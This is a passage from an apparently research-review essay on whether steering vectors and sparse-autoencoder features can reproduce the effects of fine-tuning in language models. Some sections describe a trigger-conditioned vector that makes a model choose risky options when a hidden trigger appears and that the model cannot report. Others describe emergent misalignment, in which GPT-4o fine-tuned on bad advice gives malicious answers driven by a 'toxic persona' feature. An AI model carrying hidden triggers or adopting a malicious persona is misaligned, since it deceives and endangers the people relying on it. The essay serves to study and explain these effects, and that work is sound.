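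Better support comes from an even smaller intervention. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, changed the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but only along directions they had fixed before training, partly at random. Thirteen trained numbers set how far the weights moved. Reinforcement learning on these raised the average score on six math benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% for full fine-tuning. (The headline result, a rise from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, is harder to interpret because the same untrained model scored 88.2% in the paper's other experiment.)

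Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits, far too few to describe how to do algebra, so nearly all of the method must already have been in the model. When Morris and colleagues trained the same 13 numbers on written solutions instead of with rewards, accuracy on GSM8K was 83% rather than 91%. Their explanation is that a reward provides at most one bit per attempt, all of it about correctness, whereas a written solution also contains details of wording that the model is trained to reproduce.

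*Label-Free Steering* shows that such training can work without correct answers. Vakada, Li and Ji (2026) trained about 100,000 numbers, again one vector per layer, by having the model attempt each problem many times and rewarding the most common answer. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 45.9% to 76.7% on MATH-500, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 56.0% to 79.5%. They trained the vectors on the same 500 problems they used for testing, but the vectors also raised scores on 4,500 other problems, by 24.6 and 22.9 points.

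Taking the most common answer from the untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored 73.4%, which achieved about nine-tenths of the improvement from training. So training mostly made that model give in one attempt the answer it would have given most often. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, taking the most common answer achieved only about two-fifths of the improvement.

The hard target from the first section includes only problems that the model fails repeatedly. Making a model reliable on problems it sometimes solves raises its average accuracy but doesn't help with these. None of these studies reports accuracy on the problems the model always failed before training, where I expect the gains to be much smaller.

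### Are the trained vectors sparse in a dictionary?

If the vector at layer 14 were close to a sum of a few features, a sparse feature intervention could do almost as well. Nobody seems to have tested this for vectors trained by reinforcement learning. Mayne and colleagues studied vectors computed from contrasting prompts. Hiramatsu and colleagues trained a new dictionary on the steering vectors themselves, so we can't tell from their work whether an existing dictionary would have been enough.

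The last-layer vector in Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a cosine of 0.37 with the direction for the token "To", so that direction accounts for about 14% of the vector's squared length. For a random vector, the best match among roughly 150,000 token directions would have a cosine of only about 0.07. In Llama the best cosine was 0.12, which is above chance but accounts for only about 1% of the squared length. These results are only a hint about SAE features, because token directions aren't SAE features and final-layer vectors are probably simpler than those at earlier layers.

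The missing experiment would be fairly cheap on Gemma-2-2B with the Gemma Scope SAEs:

1. Train one fixed vector at a middle layer by reinforcement learning on GSM8K.
2. Approximate it with 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 features, using orthogonal matching pursuit with negative strengths allowed.
3. Measure accuracy on new problems with each approximation, and separately on problems that the untrained model always fails.
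4. Choose a few features and train only their strengths, with the same reward.

The fourth step is important because a quite different, sparse vector might work as well as a dense trained one. Sinii and colleagues trained two vectors perpendicular to the originals at layers 14 and 15, and neither worked as well, so the direction matters.

Vakada and colleagues compute a quantity that could help choose the features. They project the reward gradient onto the directions that training is allowed to use, then take the squared length of the result. Across nine single layers, each with 3,584 trainable parameters, this squared length had a rank correlation of 0.92 with accuracy after training. One could compute it for any small group of features before training, although it describes only small changes.

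The amount of information a sparse intervention can carry doesn't rule out a sparse solution. Choosing three of 16,384 features takes about 39 bits, and three 16-bit strengths add another 48, for a total of 87 bits. The 13 numbers that improved Qwen take 208. It is still unknown whether any of the available directions has the needed effect.

### New facts

The same count sets a firm limit on how many facts the model has never seen a feature intervention can make it recite. A random ten-digit phone number contains about 33 bits, so three fixed features can make a model recite at most two such numbers. An arbitrary fixed vector for Gemma-2-2B, with 2,304 16-bit values, could hold at most about 1,100 phone numbers, and the real capacity must be much lower. The model's 2.6 billion weights have room for far more.

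A result from Vakada and colleagues may reflect this difference. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B using the correct answers, full fine-tuning reached 87.9% on the 500 training problems, compared with 77.0% using majority answers. The vectors stayed at about 76% either way. The fully fine-tuned model may have memorized some of the answers, but it may also have learned better methods from the more accurate rewards. The test on new problems covered only the vectors, so it can't separate these explanations.

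In the closest attempt to add a fact by steering, a trained vector links a new name to something the model already knows. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, gave a city a codename such as "City 12345" and trained Gemma 3 12B only on distances and compass directions from that city to others. They then asked the model which city it was and other questions about it. A single vector, trained from scratch and added only at the codename, matched or outperformed LoRA. The method also worked when the codename stood for a numerical function such as $3x+2$, which the steered model could describe in words.

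LoRA fine-tuning often amounted to adding a steering vector. Researchers fine-tuned one layer with LoRA and recorded the vector it added at each of 40 tokens, half of them from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. These vectors nearly always lay along the same line.

The model had already learned about the cities and how to multiply, so the vector only had to pick out an existing concept. Using steering to add a made-up city with its own streets and history would be a fairer test of new knowledge, but there seems to be no published attempt to do so.

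### New input-output maps

Fixed vectors can install some conditional behavior. In another of Wang, Engels and colleagues' experiments, the model had to choose risky options when a trigger appeared in the prompt and safe ones otherwise. They always added the same vector at the last token, yet the model followed the rule almost perfectly on new examples. The vector seems to make the last token attend to the trigger, because the effect disappeared when the team restored the original attention queries there. (Neither this vector nor LoRA could make the model report that it had a trigger.)

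Some results also suggest a real gap. In the reinforcement learning experiments on GSM8K, one vector per layer scored 5 to 7 points lower than full fine-tuning on three of the four models. LoRA narrowed these gaps to between 1 and 2.4 points in Sinii and colleagues' own results, although they write that it always closes such gaps. LoRA may do better because the change it makes depends on the input, but it also has more parameters.

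The clearest case is ListOps, a test of nested operations on lists of numbers. With one fixed vector per layer, Qwen3-4B scored 11.8 points lower than with full fine-tuning. With the input-dependent adapter, which used eight directions per layer, it scored only 3.1 points lower. Language models have probably had little practice at this artificial task, so they may have less existing skill for a fixed vector to activate. But fixed vectors came much closer to full fine-tuning on the other models Adila and colleagues tested, so we can't conclude that they generally fall far short on ListOps.

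### Features that appear during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning might also create new features. Researchers look for them by training a crosscoder, a dictionary that covers both the original and fine-tuned models and gives each feature a direction in each. If a feature's direction is close to zero in the original model, fine-tuning may have created it.

Fine-tuning creates fewer new features than early crosscoders suggested. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and found that the standard training method wrongly labels many features as new. A better method still found some features that were specific to the chat model and affected its behavior, including features for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal. A dictionary trained on the base model could easily lack these features,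 but some other vector might still make the base model refuse.

Narrow fine-tuning often leaves a change that a single feature can expose. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reserves part of its dictionary for differences between the original and fine-tuned models. In all ten narrowly fine-tuned models it examined, it found a relevant feature and confirmed its relevance by steering, while the two existing designs it was compared with succeeded on six and five. But this dictionary was trained after fine-tuning to capture the change, so its success can't show that a general-purpose dictionary would have contained these features.

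### Persona features

An experiment at OpenAI avoids that problem. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied a side effect of fine-tuning. GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code, or on bad advice in one area such as car maintenance, also gives malicious answers to unrelated questions. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

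The team used an SAE with 2.1 million features that they had trained on the base model before any of this fine-tuning. They steered with each of the 1,000 features whose activation increased most after fine-tuning. For ten of them, adding the feature to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made such answers less frequent. At most 10% of replies were incoherent in either case.

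The most effective was a "toxic persona" feature, which is normally active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Several of the others relate to sarcasm. In the main experiments, the increase in the toxic persona feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Adding the feature to the original model also raised the probability of the bad advice in every such training set. This suggests that fine-tuning makes the feature more active because playing a malicious character is an easy way to predict bad advice.

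Here, one existing feature produces much of a behavior that came from changing the weights. A feature can produce this behavior easily because a malicious tone suits almost any reply. Ranking features by how much they change from the original model can also pick up features related only to the training topic. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) corrects for this by comparing the misaligned model with one fine-tuned on harmless data from the same field.

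Steering with a single feature reproduces only some of the effects of fine-tuning. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, even though most of the training sets taught the model to give wrong information. A sarcasm feature did increase factual errors. No single feature produced the same mix of bad behaviors as any of the fine-tuned models. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues also caution that their fine-tuning was brief, and that longer training might change the model too much for the original SAE to describe. They steered with one feature at a time, so we don't know whether several together would reproduce a fine-tuned model's full mix of behaviors.
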